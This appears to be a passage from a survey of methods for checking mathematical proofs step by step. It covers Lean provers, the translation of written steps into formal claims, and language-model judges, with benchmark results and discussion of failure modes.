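STP has the best score both with one attempt (26.96%) and with 32 (63.21%). Two provers that build a proof one tactic at a time, checking with Lean as they go, did not get above 26% even with up to 400 proposed tactics.

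Scores fall as the segments get longer. With 128 attempts, STP solved 55.5% of the problems with three-line reference proofs and 33.36% of those with five-line proofs. A 55.5% success rate over three lines implies about 82% per line, so the product rule predicts 37% over five lines, which is fairly close to the observed rate. The match is only suggestive, because the two groups contain different problems. The rule may fit better because the prover has to find the whole segment by itself in both cases, so neither group gets extra hints.

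Yang and colleagues also found that the provers rank differently on FormalML than on the competition problems of miniF2F. They suspect that some models overfit to competition mathematics. The reversal is most striking for models that reason at length in ordinary language before writing Lean. They do very well on miniF2F, but none reached 50% on FormalML in 32 attempts.

The paper attributes this to overthinking. In one example, the prover only has to replace a + b with 1, which is given, but Kimina-Prover-Preview explains this several times and writes out the full theorem twice. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also left `sorry` in roughly a tenth of its proofs, while the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 almost never did.

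The table suggests that this account is incomplete. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did slightly better with reasoning than without on a single attempt, but worse when given more attempts. Reasoning may have led the model back to the same approach each time, so that further attempts added little. These models are also small and date from 2025. The general models in ProofGap did far better on steps than the small provers, so the FormalML result is weak evidence about current models that reason at length.

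Some of the failures occurred because the provers didn't find the right library theorem. For problems that need one, Yang and colleagues gave the provers a list of ten candidates that included the correct theorems. With the list, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning solved 69.29% of these problems within 32 attempts, up from 58.37%. STP dropped slightly, from 57.72% to 56.43%, perhaps because its training had never included such lists. STP solved one problem without the list, but with the list it wrote a much longer proof that failed. How hard a step is for a model can therefore depend on what the prompt contains.

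### Where rejected proofs stop

An evaluator can also study a failed whole proof by looking at where Lean rejects it. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a search system. A language model first makes five attempts at each theorem. If all five fail, the system keeps the part of each proof that Lean accepts, shows the model the error messages, and continues from there. It also tries to replace the rejected step with one from a fixed list of standard tactics.

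On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved 175 in its first five attempts and GPT-6 Luna proved 149. That left 69 and 95 theorems, and the rejected attempts at them show why they failed:

| What happened in at least one attempt | Claude Haiku 5.5 (69 theorems) | GPT-6 Luna (95 theorems) |
|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic tactic could not finish its step | 46 | 45 |
| Lean accepted every step, but goals remained | 41 | 56 |
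| The model used a library name that does not exist | 14 | 11 |
| An expression had the wrong type | 13 | 18 |
| Lean exceeded its recursion limit | 8 | 7 |

The counts overlap because attempts at the same theorem can fail in different ways. For more than half of the theorems, at least one attempt had no rejected steps but did not complete the proof. An evaluator that scored only step validity would give such an attempt full marks.

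Other attempts were very close to success. For 10 theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 17 with GPT-6 Luna, the system completed a proof from the rejected attempts without calling the model again. By the end of the search, it had proved 212 theorems with Haiku and 202 with Luna. Automatically repairing a single step produced 7 of the 37 proofs it added with Haiku and 21 of the 53 it added with Luna.

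A single step can block every attempt at a proof. For example, one theorem says that if a whole number n greater than 10 is both a square and a cube, then n is at least 64. Claude Haiku 5.5 assumed that n < 64, wrote n as x² and as t³, and tried to show that x < 8 and t < 4, which would leave only a few cases to check. All five attempts failed at t < 4 because Lean's tactic for nonlinear arithmetic could not derive the contradiction. The search kept the steps before it, and the model then proved the bound by cubing both sides of 4 ≤ t. If failures were independent, all five attempts would be unlikely to stop at the same step.

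Acharya and colleagues also report that the proofs from the first five attempts were short, with a median of 3 lines for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2 for GPT-6 Luna. The proofs added by the search had medians of 13 and 17 lines, respectively. Long proofs are harder to write in a single attempt, as the product rule would suggest, though the theorems left for the search were also harder to begin with.

### Letting the model choose its own steps

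If models are much better at steps than at theorems, it should help to let them split a theorem into steps while they look for a proof. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe a system from Google that does this with a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each theorem, it works as follows:

1. The model tries to prove the theorem directly and revises its proof when Lean reports errors.
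2. If that fails, it plans an argument in ordinary language, proposes some lemmas, and writes a Lean proof of the theorem that takes the lemmas for granted.
3. Lean checks this proof, in which only the lemmas may contain `sorry`. A language model then reviews whether the lemmas make the problem easier.
4. Each lemma becomes a new goal, and the system treats it in the same way. It stores proved lemmas so that other parts of the search can use them.

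Lean-IMO-Bench has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone proved 20.0% of the basic set and 3.3% of the advanced set in 128 independent attempts at each problem. LEAP proved 83.3% of the basic set and 56.7% of the advanced set with two runs per problem. On the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the model alone proved none of the 12 problems in 128 attempts, while LEAP proved all of them.

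LEAP does several things besides splitting theorems, and the comparison does not control for computing effort. Revision accounts for part of the gain. With one initial attempt and up to 20 rounds of corrections, the model proved 36.6% of the basic set. A version that splits theorems but cannot share lemmas between branches reached 73.3% and 40.0%, and sharing lemmas accounted for the rest of the gain.

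Kung and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct written proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. With 128 attempts, it proved the same share of problems as before, so having a written proof was not enough to produce a long Lean proof in one go on these problems. The difficulty of writing a long proof without an error may therefore contribute as much to the low theorem scores in ProofGap as missing intermediate claims, which are an obvious explanation.

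Other evidence on plans is mixed. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested models on advanced mathematics from 13 fields and found that the models often picked a promising approach but could not complete the Lean proof. Hints about the reasoning helped general models but sometimes made specialized provers worse.

Splitting a theorem helps only if the pieces are easier than the whole. Lean would accept a plan that rests on 2ab ≤ 0, the dead end in the running example, and LEAP's reviewer is meant to catch such plans. Without the reviewer, the system failed in all eight runs on one of the hardest Putnam problems, which the full system had solved within two runs. In one failed run, it unfolded definitions to get a lemma, then folded them back and proposed the original statement as the next lemma. Every step was valid, but the search looped until its budget ran out.

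Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such loops in *Goedel-Architect* by planning all the lemmas at the start. Their system proves the lemmas in parallel and revises the whole plan when some of them fail. Given a written proof to start from on the harder problems, it proved 597 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from past Putnam competitions, and every test problem in miniF2F.

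## Translating a model's own steps into formal claims

FormalML and ProofGap take their step goals from correct proofs. Lean can also check a solution that a model wrote in ordinary language, but only after each step is translated into a formal claim. ProofGap needed translation too, but every step was already known to be right, so an unprovable goal meant a faulty translation. When the prover fails to prove a claim from a model's own solution, the model may have made a mistake, the translator may have made one, or the prover may be too weak.

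### One faulty solution, step by step

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a short example of a true theorem with a wrong proof. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The solver writes that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that this is non-negative because both factors are. An evaluator would process the solution as follows:

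1. **Divide the text.** There are three claims: the factorization, the claim that both factors are non-negative, and the conclusion.
2. **Find what each step depends on.** The first claim depends only on the definition of p, and the second only on x ≥ −1. The conclusion depends on both claims.
3. **Translate each step.** Its premises become hypotheses of a small Lean theorem, and its claim becomes the conclusion.
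4. **Check the translation** against the original sentence, before anyone tries to prove it.
5. **Try to prove or refute the claim.** At x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the solver's product is −1, so the factorization is false. The second claim is also false, since x − 1 is negative when x is less than 1. The conclusion does follow from the two claims.
6. **Record the verdict** next to the original sentence. The first error is the factorization.

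The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and a translator can easily write it by mistake:

```lean
-- The solver's claim, which is false
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by
  sorry

-- A "corrected" translation, which is true
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by
  ring
```

Lean accepts the second version, and an evaluator who saw only that result would mark the wrong step as correct. When Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean, the model found the right factorization and returned a valid proof. A valid proof helps a user who wants the theorem proved, but it hides the error from anyone grading the original solution.

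### Four verdicts

| Verdict | How it arises | What the evaluator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Lean accepts a proof of the formal claim | The formal claim is true, and the written step is right if the translation is faithful |
| Refuted | Lean accepts a proof of the claim's negation | The formal claim is false, and the written step is wrong if the translation is faithful |
| Unproved | The prover finds neither | Nothing about the step |
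| Mistranslated | The formal claim differs in meaning from the sentence | Nothing about the step, whatever Lean reports |

One counterexample refutes a claim, even if the claim holds in other cases. The wrong factorization, for instance, gives the right value at x = 1 and x = −1.

Steps after an error need particular care because the false claim is now one of their premises. If that claim contradicts the other premises, Lean can prove both a later step's conclusion and its negation. Requiring a counterexample that satisfies all the premises avoids this problem, since no example can satisfy contradictory premises.

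### Safe: many noisy verdicts

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to choose among several solutions to the same problem. A language model splits each solution into steps. If its output is unusable, the system splits the solution at full stops and line breaks, which can cut a number at its decimal point. GPT-4o then writes a Lean claim for each step or decides that the step needs no check, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes up to 16 attempts to prove each claim. Each step ends up as "no check needed", "translation failed", "proved" or "not proved". The prover does not try to disprove claims, so "not proved" covers both false claims and true claims that were too hard to prove.

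In one of the paper's examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solver concludes the original price was $36. GPT-4o translates this as "if s = 14.40 and s = 0.4p, then p = 36", and Lean accepts the proof. The translator had to work out that 60% off means paying 0.4 of the price. If the solver had used 0.6 and answered $24, a translator who copied that mistake would also have produced a provable claim.

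To build a test set, Liu and colleagues ran the system on Llama 3.1's solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection. The system translated 30,809 of the 43,652 steps (about 71%) into valid Lean statements, which became the FormalStep dataset. The prover proved 25,017 of these statements, or 81.2%.

GPT-4o-mini then compared the statements with the original steps and rated 80.9% of them as well aligned, 0.4% as fair and 18.6% (5,733) as poor. There were almost as many poor translations as unproved statements (5,792), but Liu and colleagues do not report how much the two groups overlap. Poor translations could make up nearly all of the unproved statements, or almost a quarter of the proved ones.

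The verdicts are also only loosely related to the final answers. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps. A perfect match would be impossible because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps, but an unproved step is still only weak evidence of an error.

Safe therefore doesn't rely on any single verdict. A small neural network reads the whole sequence of verdicts and scores the solution, and the system combines this score with one from a process reward model, a model trained to score individual reasoning steps. The table shows the accuracy on 500 MATH problems when each method picks one of five solutions by Llama 3.1:

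| How the solution is chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 49.1% |
| Lean verdicts only | 55.1% |
| Process reward model only | 58.1% |
| Process reward model and a model that scores whole solutions | 59.6% |
| Process reward model and Lean verdicts | 60.0% |

The Lean verdicts helped, but here they added barely more than a second ordinary scoring model did. The advantage was larger with solutions by DeepSeek-Math, where adding the verdicts gave 52.4%, against 50.1% for the best pair of ordinary scoring models. These outcome scores measure whether the verdicts help to pick a right answer. Liu and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human judgements of each step.

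### ProofFlow: recording what each step depends on

Even when a step is translated faithfully, a prover given too many premises can bypass it. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a dependency graph. A language model lists the givens, definitions, steps and conclusion of a written proof, and links each step to the earlier items it uses. A program rejects graphs with circular links or with steps that nothing later uses. Each step then becomes a Lean lemma with only its linked items as premises.

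One example is a proof that n² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 8 when n is odd. The proof substitutes 2k + 1 for n, expands n² to 4k² + 4k + 1, and factors this as 4k(k + 1) + 1. When the prover could use every earlier result, it derived the factored form directly from n = 2k + 1. Lean accepted this derivation without checking the original step from the expansion to the factored form.

Cabral and colleagues score a translated proof with n steps by averaging over the steps:

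```text
ProofScore  =  (f₁·c₁·d₁ + f₂·c₂·d₂ + … + fₙ·cₙ·dₙ) / n
```

Here f is a language model's rating of faithfulness from 0 to 1, with 0 for any major mismatch. Both c and d are either 0 or 1, with c = 1 if Lean accepts the finished code for the step and d = 1 if the step uses the right dependencies. A lemma therefore scores 0 if it is faithful but has no accepted proof, or if it is proved but has the wrong meaning.

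ProofFlow scored 0.545 on 184 undergraduate theorems with written proofs, and 0.417 when every earlier result was available at each step. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123, and an older method that translates one step at a time into tactics scored 0.072.

These gaps overstate ProofFlow's advantage. A whole-proof translation scores zero if any part fails to compile, and only 14.1% compiled. Those that compiled averaged about 0.87. ProofFlow gets credit for each successful step, although Lean accepted every step in only 37.5% of its proofs. Under the same all-or-nothing rule, it could score at most 0.375, which would still be well ahead. The score also sets d to 1 when the system enforces its graph, so it doesn't test whether the language model drew the graph correctly.

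Of 1,737 steps, 53.3% succeeded, 38.9% failed in translation and 5.6% failed because the prover could neither prove nor refute the claim. Translation caused about seven times as many failures as proving did. Cabral and colleagues report that most of the translation failures were mismatches in meaning, not invalid Lean.

For the remaining 2.2% of steps, the system proved the claim's negation and attributed the fault to the written proof. Some of these steps were real errors. One author equated 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ with (a² − b²)(a − b), omitting a factor of three. Another refuted step was "we get (r√3/2)² + (r/2 − 1)² = 1". This is false for most r, but the author meant it as an equation to solve for r. Cabral and colleagues classify this step as an ambiguity, and an evaluator looking for errors should not count it against the solver.

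### FaithSieve: checking the translation before the claim

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the first error in proofs that GPT-4o wrote. A language model splits each proof into smaller steps, with instructions not to repair any mistakes. It then arranges the steps as a tree of proof states in ordinary language, with one branch for each case in a proof by cases.

The kind of move between two states determines what needs checking. If the solver splits a proof into cases, the cases must cover every possibility. If the solver replaces one goal with another, the new goal must imply the old one. If a single step introduces a new fact and also changes the goal, the system checks the fact separately before using it as a premise.

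Checking everything in Lean would be expensive, so a model first rates how suspicious each move looks. In the 350 olympiad proofs, this left 1,720 of 5,458 moves as candidates for formal checking. A program checks pure arithmetic. For other claims, a model writes a Lean statement and a second check compares it with the original:

```text
faithfulness  =  √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score
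```

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and the overall score covers problems such as a reversed implication or a claim that has become trivial. If the result is too low, the model has to revise the statement. Only a statement that passes goes to the prover, which has ten minutes to prove it or, if the step looks wrong, to prove its negation. A timeout counts as inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Each version had to name the first incorrect step or recognize that the proof was correct:

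| Version, using GPT-5.4 | Accuracy on 350 olympiad proofs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.43% |
| Tree of proof states, no Lean or separate review of each move | 75.71% |
| Review of each small move, no Lean | 73.43% |
| One direct judgement of the whole proof | 72.29% |
| Lean, with a looser check on translations | 70.86% |
| Lean, without the small moves | 60.86% |

When translations were checked less strictly, the version with Lean got nine fewer proofs right than the version that reviewed each small move without Lean. Removing the small moves hurt performance the most, because a claim that covers a long stretch of argument can be true even when a step inside it is wrong.

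The full system differed from direct judgement mainly in rejecting fewer correct proofs. It flagged 14 of the 153 correct proofs as wrong, while direct judgement flagged 33. Each method accepted 8 of the 197 incorrect proofs.

The full system used about 137 times as many tokens per problem as a direct judgement. To test whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain, Wang and colleagues let a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, use a similar number of tokens without Lean on 200 problems from another collection. Accuracy was 51.0% when they took the most common of 241 direct judgements, 55.5% with the best of the more elaborate reviews, and 61.0% with FaithSieve using the same model.

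One of the paper's examples shows that a correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the text beside it is correct. A solver has the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, and concludes that a = 4/3. Lean correctly proves that a is not 4/3, but the accompanying explanation wrongly gives the value as 4/5. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5.

### Can anyone guarantee a faithful translation?

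Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

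The dispute over the Navier–Stokes result is only about whether the Lean proof also shows that the written proof is correct. The critics accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) includes the result in a list of formalized theorems. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) recommends formalizing a proof one is unsure of to see whether the argument fails, but this works only if the translator follows the written argument.

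Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no translator can always give either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. Their construction starts with a polynomial in n and at least nine other variables. An author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial zero, then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists, so the translator must determine whether it does. No algorithm can do this for every polynomial, even with a device that could always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop.

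Lean can accept a translated claim even when the original refers to a number that does not exist. In a simpler example, the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. It always equals zero at x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A direct translation therefore makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

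The theorem shows that no translator can always give a correct answer. It doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics, and it allows for a translator that sometimes declines to answer. An evaluator could make "N exists" a separate claim and withhold a verdict on the algebra until someone proves that claim. Some correct steps would then never be proved, but no step would pass only because the existence of N went unchecked. Human readers have no general method for deciding whether N exists either.

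For evaluators, ordinary translation errors are the more pressing problem. In 2026, Meta announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. According to the accompanying paper, 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked through that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

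Checking small steps has worked better than that, though far from perfectly. Two human experts reviewed 135 of FaithSieve's Lean statements and judged 20 of them unfaithful. The automatic check had accepted 13 of those 20 and rejected 10 of the 115 faithful ones. About 11% of the statements it accepted were unfaithful, compared with 15% overall. Most of the unfaithful ones had extra assumptions, a weaker conclusion or a claim that had become trivial, all of which make a statement easier to prove.

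Such a small improvement is hard to reconcile with the accuracy drop of more than ten points when Wang and colleagues loosened the check. The looser check also let in claims that the system had marked as hard to translate, which may explain part of the drop.

Errors can also enter before translation, when the proof is split into smaller steps. In a separate review of 50 proofs, splitting preserved the first error in 43. It altered the other seven, so even a perfect translation of the steps would not have matched the original proof.

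*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) also reports that splitting a proof into segments makes faithful translation manageable, in this case for Euclid's geometry. A segment that follows the text closely can expose a gap in the argument that a prover working on the whole theorem may fill without anyone noticing. Small claims are also easier for a person to check. Before reporting a solution's first error, an evaluator can compare the refuted claim with the original sentence, which are usually only a few lines together. To find false passes, the evaluator has to check a random sample of the proved claims, as with ProofGap, because any of them could be a mistranslation.

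## Grading written steps with human labels and language models

Many written steps have no usable formal version. Formal libraries lack much of modern research mathematics, and even on undergraduate theorems, ProofFlow failed to translate 38.9% of the steps. People can label the steps instead, but expert labelling is slow and expensive, so language models do most of the grading. Evaluators use the human labels to decide how far to trust the models' grades.

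### What counts as a wrong step

For the test set in Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *ProcessBench*, people with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in solutions written by models. They counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions or justifications. One problem asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. A small model's solution goes roughly like this:

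1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. So cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Therefore n = 28.

The first error is in step 3, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct answer is 152. The last two steps are harder to grade, because step 4 is true and step 5 is wrong but follows from the steps before it.

Zheng and colleagues, like Uesato and colleagues, stop labeling at the first error, so annotators don't have to decide how to grade the steps that follow it. If a solver finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the later algebra may be flawless but use the wrong number, and annotators could argue indefinitely about whether it is correct. Stopping early also saves work, but the labels don't show whether the solver later makes another, unrelated mistake.

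Annotators who do continue can judge each step conditionally, taking the earlier steps as given. Steps 4 and 5 then pass, as a teacher might give marks for correct working after a mistake. Conditional labels identify each independent mistake, so they are useful for finding out what a model gets wrong.

The stricter choice is to fail every step that rests on an error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this because competition graders want the entire solution to be correct. Step 5 fails under this rule. Step 4 could pass or fail, since it is true by itself but matters to the argument only because of step 3. The strict rule therefore requires annotators to work out which steps depend on which.

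Experts disagree even on the simpler task of finding the first error. Three annotators checked each ProcessBench solution with the help of a reference solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Among those kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones. The discarded solutions probably include many of the most difficult ones, so a judge's score on the rest is likely to be somewhat too high.

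### Precision and recall

Suppose a ten-step proof has its first mistake in step 6. Steps 7, 8 and 10 rely on step 6, but step 9 does not. A judge flags steps 3, 6 and 7 as wrong.

Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags. The result depends on how the annotators labelled the steps after the mistake:

| Labelling rule | Wrong steps | Precision | Recall |
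|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated steps count as wrong | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Each step judged conditionally | 6 | 1/3 | 1/1 |

With first-error scoring, the judge gets no credit, because the first step it flagged was step 3. Scores from test sets with different rules are therefore not comparable.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because most steps are right. Under the strict rule, the judge above is correct about seven of the ten steps, but one that approved everything would be correct about six. Pandit and colleagues use a balanced score that such a judge cannot exploit:

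```text
balanced F1  =  2ab / (a + b)

a = share of wrong steps that the judge flags
b = share of right steps that the judge accepts
```

In the example, a is 2/4 and b is 5/6, so the score is 62.5%. A judge that approves everything has a = 0 and scores 0. ProcessBench uses the same formula for whole solutions, where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge correctly locates the error and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts.

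Strict labels also give more weight to mistakes that make many later steps wrong. One slip near the start of a long proof can produce a dozen wrong steps, and a judge that detects the slip may get credit for all twelve. The share of wrong steps a judge catches can therefore differ from the share of mistakes it catches.

### What the main test sets show

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, on problems from grade-school to olympiad level. The models divided their solutions into steps very unevenly, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide them again before annotation.

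Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test which kinds of error judges miss. They had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of error into correct solutions, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a circular argument. This produced 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels at much lower cost than expert annotation, but the labels are less certain. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found the changes correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, such a step lacks utility but can be valid, so a judge that looks only for invalid steps will score lower.

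Hard2Verify is the most demanding of the three. It has 200 solutions, mostly proofs, that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level and Putnam problems. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong. They gave no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the solver had justified Y and applied it properly.

| Test set | Task | Best published result in the original study |
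|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Name the first error, or report none | 87.9 (o1-mini) |
| PRMBench | Label every step | 68.8 (o1-mini on a subset, and Gemini 2.0 Thinking); people scored 83.8 |
| Hard2Verify | Label every step | 85.8 (GPT-5) |
| Hard2Verify | Name the first error, or report none | 69.7 (GPT-5) |

These results are from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. PRMBench uses its own weighted score, which is not comparable with the others.

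Weaker judges can fail by accepting most wrong steps. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 on Hard2Verify when it had to identify the first error. When it labelled every Hard2Verify step instead, its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Song and colleagues found the same bias in some process reward models. ReasonEval-7B judged 95.5% of the right steps correctly but only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

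A lenient judge can accept a step because it sounds like a normal part of a proof. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point, then treated it as an identity between polynomials and matched their coefficients. This is an error because two different polynomials can be equal at one point, as x and x² are at x = 1. The human annotators caught the mistake, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step.

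A model's grading accuracy also depends on how it is prompted and how long it reasons. GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it labelled every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one it marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points from the same change, but Seed-OSS-36B lost nearly twelve. Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's step score from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over several judgements made with little reasoning barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B, presumably because it missed the same errors each time.

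Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This could be bias toward its own work, but GPT-5 also did worst at catching Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been subtler.

### Rewriting a proof before judging it

Judging a step requires knowing what the solver has already established. If the judge sees the whole proof, it has to keep track of everything at once, and if it sees only the step, it may lack the facts it needs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to get around this by rewriting the proof into self-contained blocks, still in ordinary language:

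1. A language model divides the proof into blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. Further checks compare the blocks with the original, since the rewrite must not repair any mistakes.
2. The model judges each block separately. It sees the statements of any other blocks that the argument uses and takes them as true.
3. A final call, the calibrator, reviews the objections, discards trivial ones and decides which of the original steps are wrong.
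4. The whole process runs several times, and a step counts as wrong if any run flags it.

An early result in one olympiad solution is that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} has no opposite pair but contains both a positive and a negative number. The two statements may be pages apart in a long proof, but the block for the lemma puts them side by side, and the judge caught the error.

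Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini. With eight runs, the method caught about 90% of the wrong steps, as did a plain judge that read the original proof eight times. But the new method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

They also tried judging the original steps one at a time, which takes about as many calls as judging the blocks. When each call included the full solution, the judge flagged fewer steps. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to catch as many errors as the plain judge caught in one call. Showing the judge only the problem and a single step gave worse precision and recall. With four runs, the scores were 0.73 and 0.61, apparently for precision and recall respectively.

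Hard2Verify labels a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, which explains some of this. A judge that sees only one step can't tell that it relies on an earlier error, so it will miss such steps however well it reasons. These misses lower its recall, and also its precision, because they leave fewer correct flags relative to false ones. Missed steps can't cause false alarms, which more likely occur because a step often looks unjustified out of context.

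The block judge can miss errors in a similar way, because it assumes that earlier blocks are correct. That may be why the calibrator matters so much. When Barkallah and colleagues had the final call only match objections to the original steps, without reviewing the objections or looking for missed errors, the method did worse than the plain judge. Giving one judge the whole rewritten proof in a single call still beat the plain judge, so making the premises explicit helps even without separate checks.

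Results on research mathematics are promising but rest on little data. On 16 proofs that expert referees had reviewed, a single run of the method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 known errors and a plain judge found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Their precision was nearly the same. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors with either method, even after eight runs.

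### When a valid step looks wrong

The judges in Hard2Verify mostly erred by accepting too much, while those in *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) erred by rejecting too much, on mathematics that a school pupil could check.

The study uses equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The usual solution subtracts 2x from both sides, then subtracts 7, and finds x = −6. An altered solution might first double both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, which is pointless but valid, then reach 4x = −24 and x = −6. Other alterations add a term to both sides or move everything to the right. Others square both sides. Squaring x = −6 gives x² = 36, which is also true of x = 6, so Mazdarani and Toxtli count squaring as valid only if the solution later checks each candidate in the original equation.

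A program that does exact arithmetic supplied the labels, so there was no human disagreement. A third of the solutions were valid, a third had an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third had an error but still reached the right answer. Three small open models had to classify each solution as valid or invalid, and identify the first wrong step or report that there was none.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-Reasoning |
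|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual solutions** | | | |
| First error correctly located, or none reported | 98.1% | 86.0% | 95.9% |
| **Altered solutions** | | | |
| First error correctly located, or none reported | 24.1% | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| Valid solutions rejected | 75.6% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| Solutions with a wrong step and a wrong answer rejected | 71.7% | 68.1% | 91.4% |

The last two rows show that the verdicts on altered solutions were unreliable. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-14B rejected valid solutions more often than wrong ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models often treat the first unfamiliar step as the error. This would also explain the poor scores for locating errors. If a solution doubles both sides of an equation and then has an arithmetic mistake, a model that marks the doubling as the error will correctly reject the solution but identify the wrong step.

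A majority vote over seven answers did not fix the problem, and its results are hard to interpret. With voting, GPT-OSS 20B labeled only 18.6% of the valid altered solutions as valid, yet reported no wrong step in 95.8% of them, so its two answers contradict each other for most of these solutions. Further training greatly improved some models, but the training data contained the same six kinds of alteration as the test, so the models may have learned only to accept those.

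The models are small, and larger ones may not have this weakness. An evaluator can still test for it easily by taking solutions known to be correct, rewriting them in unusual but valid ways, and counting how many the judge rejects. The test sets above might not reveal the problem, because most of their solutions are fairly conventional.

### Giving the judge an easier question

An evaluator can also change the task so that the judge has less to decide. *Mask-Proof* hides a formula from a proof, and the judge only has to compare the model's formula with the hidden one. The judge's majority verdict matched the consensus of two experts on 96.8% of 1,273 answers.

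The difficulty is choosing which formulas to hide. A language model picked the benchmark's 292 formulas from recent research papers, selecting ones that a solver should not be able to guess from nearby text. When the researchers hid formulas at random instead, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 29.0% to 74.4%. The version of the same model that reasons before answering rose from 49.2% to 74.0%, so its advantage disappeared. Many lines in a proof only rearrange the line above, and restoring those requires little understanding. On the chosen formulas, the best of 17 models, GPT-5.2, scored 63.3%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes a similar task that hides between 30% and 90% of the eligible formulas and rules in each proof.

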